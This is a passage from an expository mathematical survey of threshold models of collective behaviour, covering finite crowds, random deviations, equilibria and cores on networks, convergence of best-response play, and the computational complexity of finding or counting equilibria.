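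Fontanari then varied the shape of the distribution using Beta distributions, which have two parameters. A small α means many people have very low thresholds, and a small β means many have very high ones. If β = 1, then F(r) = r^α, whose slope at zero is infinite when α is below 1 and zero when α is above 1. So in an infinite crowd, one instigator sets off everyone if α is below 1 and hardly anyone if it is above 1.

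If β is below 1, the transition is still at α = 1, but participation does not jump. Too many people have thresholds close to 100 percent for everyone to join, and participation grows from zero as α falls below 1, extremely slowly at first. With β = 0.5 and α = 0.9, only about one person in a thousand joins.

A finite crowd blurs the transition, because its sample of thresholds never matches F exactly. The blurred range of α shrinks in proportion to 1/√N when β = 1, but only in proportion to 1/ln N when β is below 1. Going from 100 people to 10,000 makes the range ten times narrower when β = 1 but only twice as narrow when β is below 1. Chance therefore still matters in much larger crowds if some members are very hard to persuade. Rounding errors make the exact formula impractical beyond about 100 people, so Fontanari checked these rates with simulated crowds of up to 128,000.

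A few months later, *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (Fontanari, 2026) corrected two of these results after a critique by R. Zeraoulia. The earlier paper had approximated Q_k in large crowds by F(k/N)^k, which is the probability that k people all have thresholds low enough for the final size. But somebody must also be ready to join at every size along the way, so the lowest threshold among the followers can be at most 1/N, the next lowest at most 2/N, and so on. With F(r) = r² and a crowd of 100, the approximation overstates the probability that a group of 50 can recruit itself by a factor of more than a million.

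The other correction concerns the average number of participants at α = 1 when β is below 1. The simulations gave 1.2 for β = 0.5, but the correct limit is 1/(1 − β), which is 2. At α = 1 the slope of F at zero is β, so each participant brings in β others on average, and the total is 1 + β + β² + …. The corrections did not change the exact formula, the transition at α = 1 or the two rates of shrinking.

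*Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026), a follow-up to a paper of the same title, replaces the single instigator with a share of the crowd that is committed to joining. When the other members have the smooth threshold curve 3r² − 2r³, increasing the committed share makes the equilibria merge, as a wider spread does when thresholds are normally distributed.

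| Committed share | Final participation in an infinite crowd | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 44.0% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 11.1% (one ninth) | 25% | 25% |
| 12% | 100% | none |

At a committed share of exactly one ninth, participation in an infinite crowd rises slowly to 25 percent and stops. About half of large finite crowds stall near 25 percent and the rest go on to 100, depending on whether the sample happens to have slightly too few or slightly too many people with thresholds around the tangency. The average is 62.5 percent, but hardly any crowd ends up near that level. The probability of a full cascade at the critical share stays below one half and approaches it as the crowd grows. The shortfall shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/6), so it was still visible in simulated crowds of ten million.

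### When people act a little at random

So far chance has affected only who is in the crowd, and each person has followed their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds in which people sometimes act against their thresholds at random. They found that a little of this randomness often makes outcomes more predictable, though one would expect it to make them even harder to predict.

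In their model, a person with threshold T joins or stays in with probability

1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where L is the previous period's participation and both T and L are percentages. The number m controls how closely people follow their thresholds. With m = 0.2, the setting they used most, a person whose threshold has just been met joins half the time. Someone ten points short of their threshold joins about 12 percent of the time, and someone thirty points short about once in 400 periods. Macy and Evtushenko also let participants leave, because otherwise random joining would eventually bring in everyone.

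One study drew 100 crowds of 100 people from Granovetter's normal distribution at its critical standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, nearly everyone joined in 25 percent of the crowds, and the others fell short of that. The standard deviation of participation across crowds was 42 percentage points. With m = 0.2, every crowd reached full participation, and the variation between crowds had almost vanished within 25 periods.

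Only a quarter of crowds succeeded without randomness, whereas Ishikawa and Fontanari's limit would suggest one half at a tangency. The share was still about a quarter with 1,000 people. Slow convergence to the limit is a plausible reason, although they derived the rate for Beta distributions.

Macy and Evtushenko's formula adds randomness, but it also replaces a sharp threshold with a gradual one. To check whether the randomness was responsible for crowds escaping the low equilibrium, they tested a version in which people had sharp thresholds but disobeyed them 3 percent of the time, matching the average error rate in the main model. The crowds still escaped.

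The equation F(r) = r helps explain why. Their formula gives the probability that T plus a random disturbance is at or below L, and with m = 0.2 the disturbance has a standard deviation of about 9.1. So on average, a crowd whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 12.2 behaves like one with a standard deviation of √(12.2² + 9.1²), or about 15.2. That is well above the critical value, so the low equilibrium no longer exists.

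Randomness helps much less in small groups. With ten people, the variation between groups after 100 periods was 21 points with randomness and 27 without it. A small group has wider gaps between its thresholds and fewer people to cross them by accident. With 1,000 people, every crowd reached full participation within ten periods.

Randomness in individual decisions also helps less when thresholds are uniformly distributed. Macy and Evtushenko moved the gap in Granovetter's crowd to a random position. Without randomness in decisions, the riot could then stop anywhere, and its final size varied by 31 points. Adding that randomness reduced the variation only modestly, and average participation stayed near one half. The curve for uniformly distributed thresholds runs along the diagonal, so no level of participation attracts the crowd much more strongly than the others.

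Randomness makes outcomes less predictable in some crowds. If thresholds are high and there are too few instigators, a crowd that follows its thresholds exactly always fails. With randomness, some of these crowds produce accidental instigators and succeed, while others still fail. Randomness adds to the spread of thresholds, so it can move a crowd from well below its critical value to near it. This changes which crowds have unpredictable outcomes.

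In the simulations, random behaviour never caused a cascade to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Macy and Evtushenko infer that unexpected failures of mobilisation are more likely to result from who turned up, and unexpected successes from an individual acting out of character. They suggest the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union as possible examples of unexpected success, but they tested the idea only on simulated crowds.

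## Equilibria when players respond to their neighbours

When everyone in a crowd watches everyone else, two people with the same threshold see almost the same number of rioters. On a network, each person sees only part of the crowd, so people with equal thresholds can make different choices. Granovetter took a first step towards networks by counting friends double. In his example, a person with a threshold of 50 percent joins a riot when only 48 percent of the crowd is rioting, because many of the rioters are friends.

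Granovetter's arithmetic works for any weight. Suppose a person has d friends in a crowd of 100, and each friend counts w times as much as a stranger. The weighted size of the crowd is then 100 + (w − 1)d, and each rioting friend adds an extra w − 1 to the count of rioters.

Under this formula, friendships can stop the riot in the uniform crowd at its first step. After the instigator breaks a window, only the person with a threshold of 1 percent can join next, because nobody else would respond to a single rioter, even a friend who counts double. If the instigator is a stranger, that person perceives one rioter out of 100 + d, which is below 1 percent for anyone with a friend in the crowd. So if that person has friends there, the riot grows only if the instigator is one of them. This helps explain why the uniform crowd most commonly ended with one rioter in Danforth's simulations.

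Giving friends double weight changes nothing in the gapped crowd. Someone with a threshold of 2 percent and d friends, one of whom is the instigator, perceives 2 rioters out of 100 + d, which is less than 2 percent. At triple weight the same person perceives 3 out of 100 + 2d, and joins if they have at most 25 friends. Granovetter reported that heavier weights made a change in the outcome more likely, and that the effect was largest when people knew about a quarter of the group on average. He could not explain the second result. Part of the reason may be that, under this formula, having more friends makes it more likely that the instigator is one of them but also dilutes each friend's influence.

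Granovetter also tried to derive the distribution of outcomes across all possible friendship networks, but got only "unmanageable convolutions". Later authors mostly take one network as given and look for the game's equilibria on it.

### The least and the greatest equilibrium

Every threshold game has a least and a greatest equilibrium, for any network and any thresholds. The proof is the same as when players respond to the whole crowd, but it uses sets of people instead of numbers. For any set A of participants, let B(A) be the set of players who want to join when the players in A participate. Link weights are never negative, so adding people to A cannot reduce anyone's weighted number of participating neighbours. Therefore, if A' contains A, then B(A') contains B(A).

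1. Start with nobody joining. The first to join are the players whose thresholds are zero or negative. Call them A₁.
2. A₁ contains the empty set, so B(A₁) contains B(empty set), which is A₁. By the same reasoning every later set contains the one before it, and nobody who has joined wants to leave.
3. With n players, the set can grow at most n times. It stops at a set L for which B(L) = L, which is an equilibrium.
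4. Let E be any equilibrium. E contains the empty set, so B(E), which equals E, contains A₁. Repeating the step shows that E contains every later set, including L.

L is therefore the least equilibrium. Starting with everyone participating and letting players leave gives the greatest equilibrium in the same way. If some players are exactly at their thresholds, the least equilibrium can be smaller when they stay out than when they join.

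The argument also works with more than two actions, as in *supermodular* games, a broad class of games with strategic complements in which players may choose among many levels of activity and may have several best responses. According to *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024), a player in such a game always has a largest and a smallest best response, so the downward process can use the largest and the upward process the smallest.

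The equilibria between the two extremes are also ordered. For any two equilibria, there is a smallest equilibrium that contains both and a largest equilibrium that both contain. The same holds for any larger collection, so the equilibria form a complete lattice. Alfred Tarski's fixed-point theorem implies this for any process in which more participation never leads to less, and Donald Topkis and Xavier Vives established it for games. The theorem guarantees that these equilibria exist but doesn't give a way to find them. Merging two equilibria may not produce another, because the merged group can attract people who stayed out of each one separately.

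There can be many equilibria in between. One circle of Schelling's reading lamps has two, all lit and all dark, so ten separate circles have 2^10, or 1,024. Connected networks can also have very many. In *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, Dall'Asta (2021) studied random networks whose players had normally distributed fractional thresholds. Using methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, he found that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of players.

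For large random networks, Dall'Asta also gives a counterpart of the equation F(r) = r, which finds the share of people who join in the least equilibrium. Suppose everyone has three neighbours, and let h be the probability that a neighbour of someone who has not joined has joined. That neighbour can have responded only to their own two other neighbours, so

h = (1 − h)²F(0) + 2h(1 − h)F(1/3) + h²F(2/3).

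The three terms cover the cases in which none, one or both of those two have joined. A randomly chosen person responds to all three neighbours, so the share of people who join is

r = (1 − h)³F(0) + 3h(1 − h)²F(1/3) + 3h²(1 − h)F(2/3) + h³F(1).

Suppose 10 percent of people always join, and the rest divide equally among thresholds of one third, two thirds and 1. The first equation reduces to h = 0.1 + 0.6h, so h is 0.25 and r is 32.5 percent. If the same people all responded to the whole crowd, participation would stop at 10 percent, because the next threshold is one third. On the network, a person with a threshold of one third joins if just one of their three neighbours does, and many people have an always-joining neighbour by chance. The calculation is exact on networks without loops and usually a good approximation on large random networks with few links per person.

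### The cohesion test

When everyone has the same fractional threshold q, there is a simple test, based on the cohesion of groups, for whether a pattern of joining is an equilibrium. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their neighbours inside the group. A group's cohesion is therefore the smallest such share among its members.

Feng and de Raaij (2026) prove in their lecture notes *Cascade Models* that a pattern is an equilibrium exactly when the people who join are q-cohesive and the people who stay out are (1 − q)-cohesive. A participant is content if at least a share q of their neighbours also join. A person who stays out is content if at most a share q of their neighbours join, or equivalently, if at least a share 1 − q stay out. This assumes that a player exactly at the threshold is content with either action. If such players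 always join, as in Granovetter's model, each person who stays out needs strictly more than a share 1 − q of their neighbours to stay out too.

The test implies that a fully connected group with one common threshold cannot be divided. Suppose k out of n people join. For each participant, the share of neighbours who also join is (k − 1)/(n − 1), and for each person who stays out, the share who also stay out is (n − k − 1)/(n − 1). The first share must be at least q and the second at least 1 − q, so together they must be at least 1, but they add up to only (n − 2)/(n − 1). In Granovetter's crowds, the division between rioters and bystanders comes entirely from differences in thresholds, whereas on a network people with identical thresholds can also settle on different actions.

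In one of Morris's examples, the population is divided into regions arranged in a line. Each person interacts with everyone else in their own region and with one person in each neighbouring region. With nine people per region, each person has ten neighbours. If one whole region joins and everybody else stays out, each participant has eight neighbours who join, and each person in an adjacent region has one. The pattern is therefore an equilibrium for any q above 0.1 and up to 0.8.

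Suppose instead that people stand in a single line and watch only the person on each side. The last participant before a boundary and the first non-participant beyond it each have half of their neighbours participating. Both actions can therefore coexist in equilibrium only if q is exactly one half, which makes the people at the boundary indifferent. Morris shows that for q = 1/2 an equilibrium with both actions exists, provided that the number of people within n steps of a person grows more slowly than exponentially in n.

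### Cores

The cohesion test only checks a given pattern, but when everyone has the same absolute threshold k, a procedure from sociology finds the greatest equilibrium directly. *Minimum Effort Games on Networks* (Harkins, 2016) takes the procedure from Stephen Seidman, who proposed it in 1983. It repeatedly deletes everyone with fewer than k links to the people who remain. This leaves the k-core, the largest group whose members all have at least k links to other members. The same thing happens in the game if everyone starts by joining and leaves when fewer than k of their neighbours remain, so the k-core is the greatest equilibrium.

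A circle of lamps is its own 2-core. If we cut one link, the circle becomes a line, whose 2-core is empty, and every lamp goes off. Harkins proves that removing a link lowers a player's *coreness*, the highest k for which they belong to the k-core, by at most one. But it can lower everyone's at once, as it does in the circle.

In Harkins's own game, players choose any level of effort. Player i's payoff is the sum, over all neighbours, of the smaller of their two efforts, minus x_i²/2, where x_i is player i's effort. At effort x, a little more effort lowers the payoff by about x per unit and raises it by one per unit for each neighbour who is making more effort. A player therefore wants to raise their effort to k if at least k neighbours do the same, so each level of effort is its own threshold game. In the greatest equilibrium, each player's effort equals their coreness. For example, four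 mutual friends each make an effort of 3, while someone who knows only one of them makes an effort of 1.

### Different thresholds on one network

Cores require a common absolute threshold, and the cohesion test a common fractional one. Langtry and colleagues, who issued a new version of their 2024 paper in April 2026, handle arbitrary thresholds by moving the differences into the network. They rescale the links player by player:

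- If player i's threshold k_i is positive, divide the weights of i's links by k_i. The condition S_i ≥ k_i then becomes S_i/k_i ≥ 1.
- If k_i is zero, keep i's links and add a link of weight 1 to a "shadow" player who always joins.
- If k_i is negative, divide i's links by the size of k_i without its sign, and add a shadow link of weight 2. The rescaled total is S_i/|k_i| + 2, which is at least 1 exactly when S_i ≥ k_i.

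After this, each player joins when their rescaled total is at least 1. The greatest equilibrium of the original game is therefore the 1-core of the rescaled network, found by summing weights instead of counting links.

The following network adapts an example from their paper. Player A has a threshold of −1, so A always joins and has a shadow link. At the start of each round, every player's rescaled total includes only the players who remain.

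| Player | Threshold | Links and weights | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | B 1, D 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | A 1, C 1, D 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | B 1, F 1, Q 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | A 1, B 1, E 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| E | 2 | D 1, F 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| F | 2 | C 1, E 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Q | 4 | C 2, R 2 | 1 | 0.5 (deleted) | |
| R | 4 | Q 2 | 0.5 (deleted) | | |

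R leaves first, because its total is only 0.5 even with Q's support. Q depended on R's support, so it leaves in the second round. In the third round, none of the remaining players has a total below 1, so the greatest equilibrium consists of A to F.

To find the least equilibrium, Langtry and colleagues reverse the two actions. A player whose links have a total weight of d_i stays out when the neighbours who stay out have a weight above d_i − k_i, which is the player's threshold for staying out. The greatest equilibrium of the reversed game is the largest group that can stay out together, and everybody outside this group joins in the least equilibrium of the original game. In the example, A's threshold for staying out is 2 + 1 = 3, but A's links have a total weight of only 2, so A cannot be in the group. B's threshold is 3 − 2 = 1, and C and D together give B a weight of 2, so B stays out.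 C to R also stay out, so the least equilibrium consists of A alone.

This game has one more equilibrium, in which A, B and D join. They form a triangle, so B and D each see two participants, while C and E each see only one. Checking whether a group is an equilibrium is easy, since every member must have a rescaled total of at least 1 from the other members and the shadow player, and everyone else must have less than 1. Finding all the equilibria is much harder, because the method does not reduce the number of groups to check.

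### Small changes in a link

Strengthening a link or lowering a threshold never removes anyone from the least or the greatest equilibrium. Langtry and colleagues point out that no stronger claim holds in general, because a given change may affect nobody or everybody.

In the example, weakening the link between E and F from 2 to 1 does not change the greatest equilibrium, because E and F still have rescaled totals of exactly 1. Weakening it to 0.98 lowers both totals to 0.99, so E and F leave. C then has only B and leaves too, so only A, B and D remain. Cutting the link between B and D altogether, with the other links at their original weights, changes nobody's action, because B still has A and C, and D still has A and E.

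In the linear-quadratic game of Ballester and colleagues, players choose how much to do. Any weakening of a link makes the players near it do a little less, their neighbours respond by a smaller amount, and the effect fades with distance. When players have only two actions, as in a threshold game, an effect can instead spread through the whole network at full strength or stop at the first person it reaches.

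This also affects which player matters most. Langtry and colleagues set the link between E and F to 1.98 and look for the *key player*, whose removal reduces total participation most. Removing B or D makes everyone except A leave. Removing A makes nobody else leave, although A is the only player who joins regardless of the others. When players in the same network instead choose how much to do, the key player is E, whose removal reduces total activity more than one and a half times as much as removing D does.

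### Moving between equilibria

Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, shows how to construct the equilibria whose existence the lattice theorem guarantees, and which of them players can reach from a given start. In his example, each of six players wants to join when more than 60 percent of their neighbours do.

| Player | Neighbours | Joins when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 joins |
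| 2 | 3, 4, 6 | at least two of them join |
| 3 | 2 | 2 joins |
| 4 | 2, 5 | both join |
| 5 | 4 | 4 joins |
| 6 | 1, 2 | both join |

There are four equilibria: nobody joins; players 2, 3, 4 and 5 join; players 1, 2, 3 and 6 join; or everybody joins. The cohesion test confirms the second. Participants need 0.6 of their neighbours inside the group, and the lowest share among them is player 2's, at two thirds. Players who stay out need 0.4 of their neighbours outside the group, and the lowest share among them is player 6's, at half.

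Neary uses two one-way processes. In *contagion up*, players who want to join do so, but nobody leaves. In *contagion down*, players who want to leave do so, but nobody joins. He does not think that people behave this way, but both processes are easy to follow. Each player moves at most once, and the order of moves does not affect the outcome, because one person's joining never makes another less willing to join.

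Only players 2 and 3 join in both of the middle equilibria. They are not an equilibrium by themselves, because player 2 needs two participating neighbours and has one. Contagion down makes player 2 leave and then player 3, so the largest equilibrium contained in both is the one where nobody joins. Together, the two equilibria include all six players, which is already an equilibrium.

Starting from the overlap of any two equilibria, contagion down leads to the largest equilibrium contained in both. Each player outside the overlap stays out in at least one of the two equilibria, where at least as many of their neighbours join as in the overlap, so none of them wants to enter. Departures can only make them more reluctant, so contagion down stops at an equilibrium. Any equilibrium contained in both lies inside the overlap, and contagion down never removes its members because they give one another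 enough support to stay. To find the smallest equilibrium that contains both, Neary merges the two groups of joiners and applies contagion up.

Applying contagion down and contagion up one after the other, in either order, gives an equilibrium from any starting point. Suppose players 2, 4, 5 and 6 are joining. Contagion down removes 6, because player 1 is not joining, and then 2, 4 and 5. Contagion up then adds nobody, so the result is the equilibrium where nobody joins. If contagion up is applied first, it adds 1 and 3, and nobody wants to leave afterwards, so the result is the equilibrium where everybody joins.

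Neary proves that these two outcomes are the smallest and largest equilibria that players can reach by best responses in any order. Players cannot reach a smaller one because the people left after contagion down support one another well enough that none of them ever leaves, and they cannot reach a larger one because the people still outside after contagion up never have enough reason to join.

Players cannot always reach every equilibrium within those limits. From the same start, they can reach the one in which 2, 3, 4 and 5 participate if player 3 joins and player 6 then leaves. They cannot reach the one in which 1, 2, 3 and 6 participate, because 4 and 5 would have to leave, and they support each other until 2 leaves. Player 2 leaves only if 3 and 6 are both out. But neither 3 nor 6 will join without 2, and 4 alone is not enough to bring 2 back, so everyone ends up out.

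Each best response can narrow the range of reachable equilibria but never widen it. The first move can already settle a good deal:

| First move from 2, 4, 5 and 6 | Smallest reachable equilibrium | Largest reachable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 joins | Everybody | Everybody |
| 3 joins | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Everybody |
| 6 leaves | Nobody | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |

The range cannot widen, even if several players move at the same time. It can narrow at most once for each player whose action differs between its two ends, so it eventually stops changing, even if the players keep switching.

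Neary also proves a converse for games with two actions. Given any two equilibria, one containing the other, there is a starting point from which contagion down leads to the smaller and contagion up to the larger. To find it, he begins with the larger equilibrium and goes through the players outside the smaller one, removing each if contagion up would still restore the larger. For the equilibrium where players 2, 3, 4 and 5 join and the one where nobody does, going through the players in numerical order removes 2 and 5 and leaves 3 and 4. From there, all four end up joining if player 2 responds first and player 5 second, but nobody ends up joining if player 3 responds first.

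## How play adjusts over time and what can be computed

In Neary's six-player example, the order in which players responded determined which equilibrium they reached. The outcome can also depend on whether players may leave after joining, and on whether they move at the same time or one at a time.

### Staying in or leaving again

Rendsvig compares an irreversible rule with a reversible one. Under the irreversible rule, as in Neary's contagion up, nobody who has joined ever leaves. Under the reversible rule, players choose again in every period, and participants leave if too few of their neighbours are still taking part. Adam and colleagues note that most work on cascades assumes irreversible joining, an assumption they think fits badly where people change their opinions back and forth or recover from an infection.

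In irreversible play, each player moves at most once, so a game with n players stops within n steps. Reversible play follows the same path if all the initial participants have enough support to stay, because nobody leaves in the first step and support never falls after that. A crowd that starts with no participants meets this condition, so Granovetter's process ends at the same point under both rules.

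Irreversible and reversible play can end at different points when somebody outside the game picks the first participants. Suppose a company persuades one person to switch to a new messaging app, and everyone, including her, wants to use it only if at least two friends do. Under the irreversible rule, play stops with one user who would rather go back, so the end point is not an equilibrium. Under the reversible rule, she gives up the app. From the same start, irreversible play always leaves at least as many participants as reversible play.

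Two players can produce every kind of outcome. A and B are linked only to each other, and each wants to do what the other is doing. At the start, A has joined and B has not.

| How they play | What happens |
|---|---|
| Joining is irreversible | Both end up joining |
| Reversible, B responds first | Both end up joining |
| Reversible, A responds first | Both end up staying out |
| Reversible, both respond at once | They swap actions in every period, for ever |

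In the last case, A leaves because B was out, and B joins because A was in. A is now out and B is in, so both switch again.

### Why play settles when players take turns

On an undirected network, where each link has the same weight in both directions, reversible play always stops if only one player moves at a time. The proof uses a potential, a single function of all players' actions that changes by exactly a player's payoff gain whenever that player alone switches.

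Write a_i = 1 if player i joins and 0 otherwise, g_ij for the weight of the link between i and j, g_i for the total weight of i's links, and t_i for i's fractional threshold. In Pęski's game with weights on the links, joining pays the sum of g_ij a_j over i's neighbours, minus g_i t_i, and staying out pays 0. The potential is

Φ = ½ Σ g_ij a_i a_j − Σ g_i t_i a_i,

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of players and the second over all players. To check it, let player i switch from 0 to 1 while everybody else stays put. Each link between i and a participant j appears twice in the first sum, as g_ij and as g_ji, so with the factor of ½ the first term rises by the sum of g_ij a_j. The second term lowers Φ by g_i t_i. The total change is exactly what i gains by joining. If g_ij and g_ji were different, the first term would rise by their average, which is not what i receives.

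The same function works for the coordination game of Adam and colleagues, because a player gains the same amount by switching in both games.

Every switch that benefits the mover raises Φ, so play can never return to an earlier pattern. There are finitely many patterns, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium, where nobody gains by switching alone.

When a player is exactly at their threshold, switching leaves Φ unchanged. If all links have weight 1, we can avoid this by changing a threshold of three neighbours to 2.5, for example. The player behaves the same way, but nobody is ever indifferent, and each switch raises Φ by at least ½. With L links and n players, Φ always lies between −(L + n/2) and L + n/2, so there can be at most 4L + 2n switches. For 100 players with ten links each, the limit is 2,200 switches.

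For A and B, with thresholds of one half, Φ is 0 when they match and −½ when they do not. If they are mismatched and only one switches, that player gains ½ and Φ rises to 0. If both switch at once, each expects to gain ½, but they remain mismatched and Φ stays at −½.

Earlier work had shown that a potential function exists when all players have the same threshold, according to Vanelli's *On network games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* (2019). Vanelli proved that one also exists when thresholds differ, but not if even a single player who copies others is linked to one who does the opposite.

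One-way influence can also keep play from settling. Suppose A copies B, B copies C, and C copies A, and only A has joined. C joins, A leaves, B joins, C leaves, A joins, and B leaves. These six best responses, made one at a time, return the players to where they started. If the players move in random order, they will eventually reach an equilibrium, because Neary's one-way processes always provide some sequence of best responses that leads to one. If they all move at once, they never reach an equilibrium, and the sole participant changes from A to C to B and back to A every three periods.

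### When everyone moves at once

Adam and colleagues prove that when players on an undirected network update their actions simultaneously, play ends either at an equilibrium or in a cycle of two patterns, whatever the thresholds and starting pattern. In the long run, each player therefore either keeps one action or changes it in every period. With n players, play reaches the equilibrium or cycle within cn² steps, where c is a constant that does not depend on the network, the thresholds or the starting pattern.

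Their argument turns simultaneous play into turn-taking. Every player gets a twin who starts with the same action. Each link between neighbours i and j is replaced by two links, one from i to j's twin and one from j to i's twin, so the original players respond only to twins and the twins only to originals. The originals move in odd periods and the twins in even ones. The originals then take the same actions as the players in the odd periods of the simultaneous game, and the twins take those of the even periods. If actions in the turn-taking game eventually stop changing, all later odd periods of the simultaneous game are alike, and so are all later even periods. The simultaneous game therefore ends in a cycle of length at most two.

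To prove that the turn-taking stops, Adam and colleagues add neighbours with fixed actions until every player follows the majority of their neighbours. For example, a player with four neighbours and a threshold of one gets five extra neighbours, four who always join and one who never does. A majority of the nine is five, so the player still needs one of the original four to join.

Now a player switches only if most neighbours are doing the opposite, so each switch reduces the number of links whose two ends disagree. That number cannot fall below zero. Players who move in the same period have no links to one another, so their switches cannot cancel out as those of A and B did.

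The same count limits the number of steps. The enlarged network has 14L + 6n links, which is less than 7n² for any network of n players. If nobody has more than ten links, the total is at most 76n, so the time grows at most in proportion to the number of players. For trees, and for circles with an even number of players, Adam and colleagues lower the limit to n steps.

The circle result holds because each player, observed every second period, can change action only once. Each player has two neighbours and, leaving aside those who always or never join, a threshold of one or two. Every such player has one action that, once taken, is always taken again two periods later. For example, if two neighbours both have a threshold of one and the first joins, the second joins in the next period, which makes the first join again in the period after that.

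Adam and colleagues credit the computer scientist Eric Goles-Chacc, whose 1980 thesis in Grenoble proved similar limits on cycles and time for cellular automata, in which cells on a network update by fixed rules. Kaaser, Mallmann-Trenn and Natale (2015), in *On the Voting Time of the Deterministic Majority Process*, credit the two-period result for majority rule to Goles and Olivos in 1980 and, independently, to Poljak and Sůra in 1983. *Convergence Properties of Dynamic Processes on Graphs* (2024) traces the n² limit on time to Fogelman and colleagues in 1983.

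Adam and colleagues suspected that n² was too high and conjectured that 2n steps are always enough. In 2013, Frischknecht, Keller and Wattenhofer disproved this by building networks on which majority rule takes n² steps, up to a small factor. Their players keep their current action in a tie, which differs from the rule of Adam and colleagues, but a network of twice the size can reproduce this behaviour under that rule, so the conjecture still fails. Such slow networks are special. Kaaser and colleagues observe that majority rule settles in a single round when everybody watches everybody.

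### Finding one equilibrium and counting them all

Computer scientists call a problem easy if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Finding the least and greatest equilibria is easy. Each round of joining or leaving requires checking every player once, and at most n rounds change anything, so 1,000 players require at most about a million checks. Testing every pattern would require checking 2^1000 patterns. Following play forward from a given start is also easy, because each period is a simple calculation and play repeats after at most about 7n² periods.

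Counting the equilibria is much harder. A circle of 30 players can have 1,024 equilibria if the thresholds repeat in the pattern 1, 1, 2. Each of the ten pairs of adjacent players with a threshold of one can then settle on joining or staying out, whatever the other pairs do.

The circle has even more two-step cycles. Its players divide into two sides, with links only between the sides. If one side plays its part in one equilibrium while the other plays its part in any other equilibrium, each side responds to the other, so they swap equilibria in the next period and swap back in the period after. Adam and colleagues prove that a network of this kind with F equilibria has exactly F(F − 1)/2 two-step cycles. A and B have two equilibria and one cycle, and the circle of 30 has 523,776 cycles.

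A circle is regular enough that a formula gives its number of equilibria, but Adam and colleagues prove that counting equilibria in general is #P-complete. The class #P ("sharp P") consists of the counting versions of problems in NP, which are yes-or-no questions where a proposed solution can be checked quickly. For example, NP includes the question of whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true, and #P includes the question of how many choices do. A problem is complete for its class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete or #P-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

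The proof translates a formula into a network. Each variable becomes a group of players who must act alike in equilibrium, and joining stands for "true". For the formula "x and y", setting both variables to true gives one equilibrium, and so does setting both to false. Each of the two remaining settings leaves three pairs of players copying each other like A and B, so it gives 2^3 = 8 equilibria, for a total of 18. In general, anyone who could count the equilibria could calculate how many settings make the formula true, a problem already known to be #P-complete. The result holds even if everybody has a threshold of two neighbours, so the difficulty does not come from differences in thresholds. In that case, nobody joins in the least equilibrium, and exactly the players in the 2-core join in the greatest.

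Running play backwards is hard as well. Adam and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any pattern of actions leads to a given pattern under simultaneous play. An equilibrium leads to itself, so the question matters only for other patterns. Their proof again encodes a formula. Each variable gets two players, one for "true" and one for "false". The two share a neighbour with a threshold of one who has just joined, so at least one of them was participating in the period before. They also share a neighbour with a threshold of two who has just stayed out, so they were not both participating. Exactly one of them was, which fixes the variable's value. Further players with a threshold of one, who have all joined, ensure that every part of the formula is true. An earlier pattern therefore exists only if the formula has a solution.

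Kaaser and colleagues show that under majority rule it is easy to find how long play takes from a given start, but deciding whether any start takes at least k rounds is NP-complete.

### The best pattern and the best equilibrium

Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Some coordination problems are harder than others*, studied how hard it is to find the pattern with the highest total payoff, the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and the pattern with the highest potential. Their threshold game is the coordination game of Adam and colleagues, in which players get 1 − t for matching on joining and t for matching on staying out.

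These can differ even in a small group. Suppose K1 and K2 are keen players with a threshold of 0.1, and C, R1, R2 and R3 are reluctant players with a threshold of 0.6. K1 is linked to K2, K2 to C, and C to R1, and R1, R2 and R3 are all linked to one another.

| Who joins | Total payoff | Potential | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.7 | 0 | Yes |
| K1 and K2 | 6.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
| K1, K2 and C | 6.7 | 0.5 | No |
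| R1, R2 and R3 | 3.3 | −1.2 | Yes |
| Everybody | 6.3 | 0.3 | Yes |

The highest total payoff requires C to join, but C would then get 0.4 by matching K2 and could get 0.6 by leaving to match R1. When C leaves, the potential rises by C's gain of 0.2, but the total payoff falls by 0.1 because K2 loses more than C and R1 together gain. In the best equilibrium, therefore, only K1 and K2 join.

Deligkas and colleagues prove that the highest total payoff and the highest potential can both be found quickly on any network, by turning each task into a minimum-cut problem. The method adds one point for joining and one for staying out, and connects every player to both. Each link is weighted by what is lost when its two ends are separated, so the cut into two parts with the smallest total weight gives the best division of the players. This works if, for every pair of neighbours, the two matched outcomes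 together are worth at least as much as the two mismatched ones. In terms of potential, the difference between them is g_ij, which is never negative. A pattern with the highest potential is always an equilibrium, since nobody can raise the potential by switching alone. *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games* (2023) contains the same result for the potential.

Deligkas and colleagues prove that finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, even in some games with only two different thresholds. If both thresholds are at most one half, the best equilibrium is for everybody to join, and if both are at least one half, it is for nobody to join. The problem is also easy if the thresholds are exactly 0 and 1. In every other case, with one threshold below one half and the other above, it is NP-hard.

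The proof uses the problem of choosing as few people as possible so that every trio on a list includes at least one of them. It assigns each trio a player whose participation adds a great deal to the total payoff, but who will stay in only if someone from the trio joins. Each trio member who joins lowers the total, so the best equilibrium includes as few of them as possible. If the outcome did not have to be an equilibrium, the valuable players could simply join, as C does in the example.

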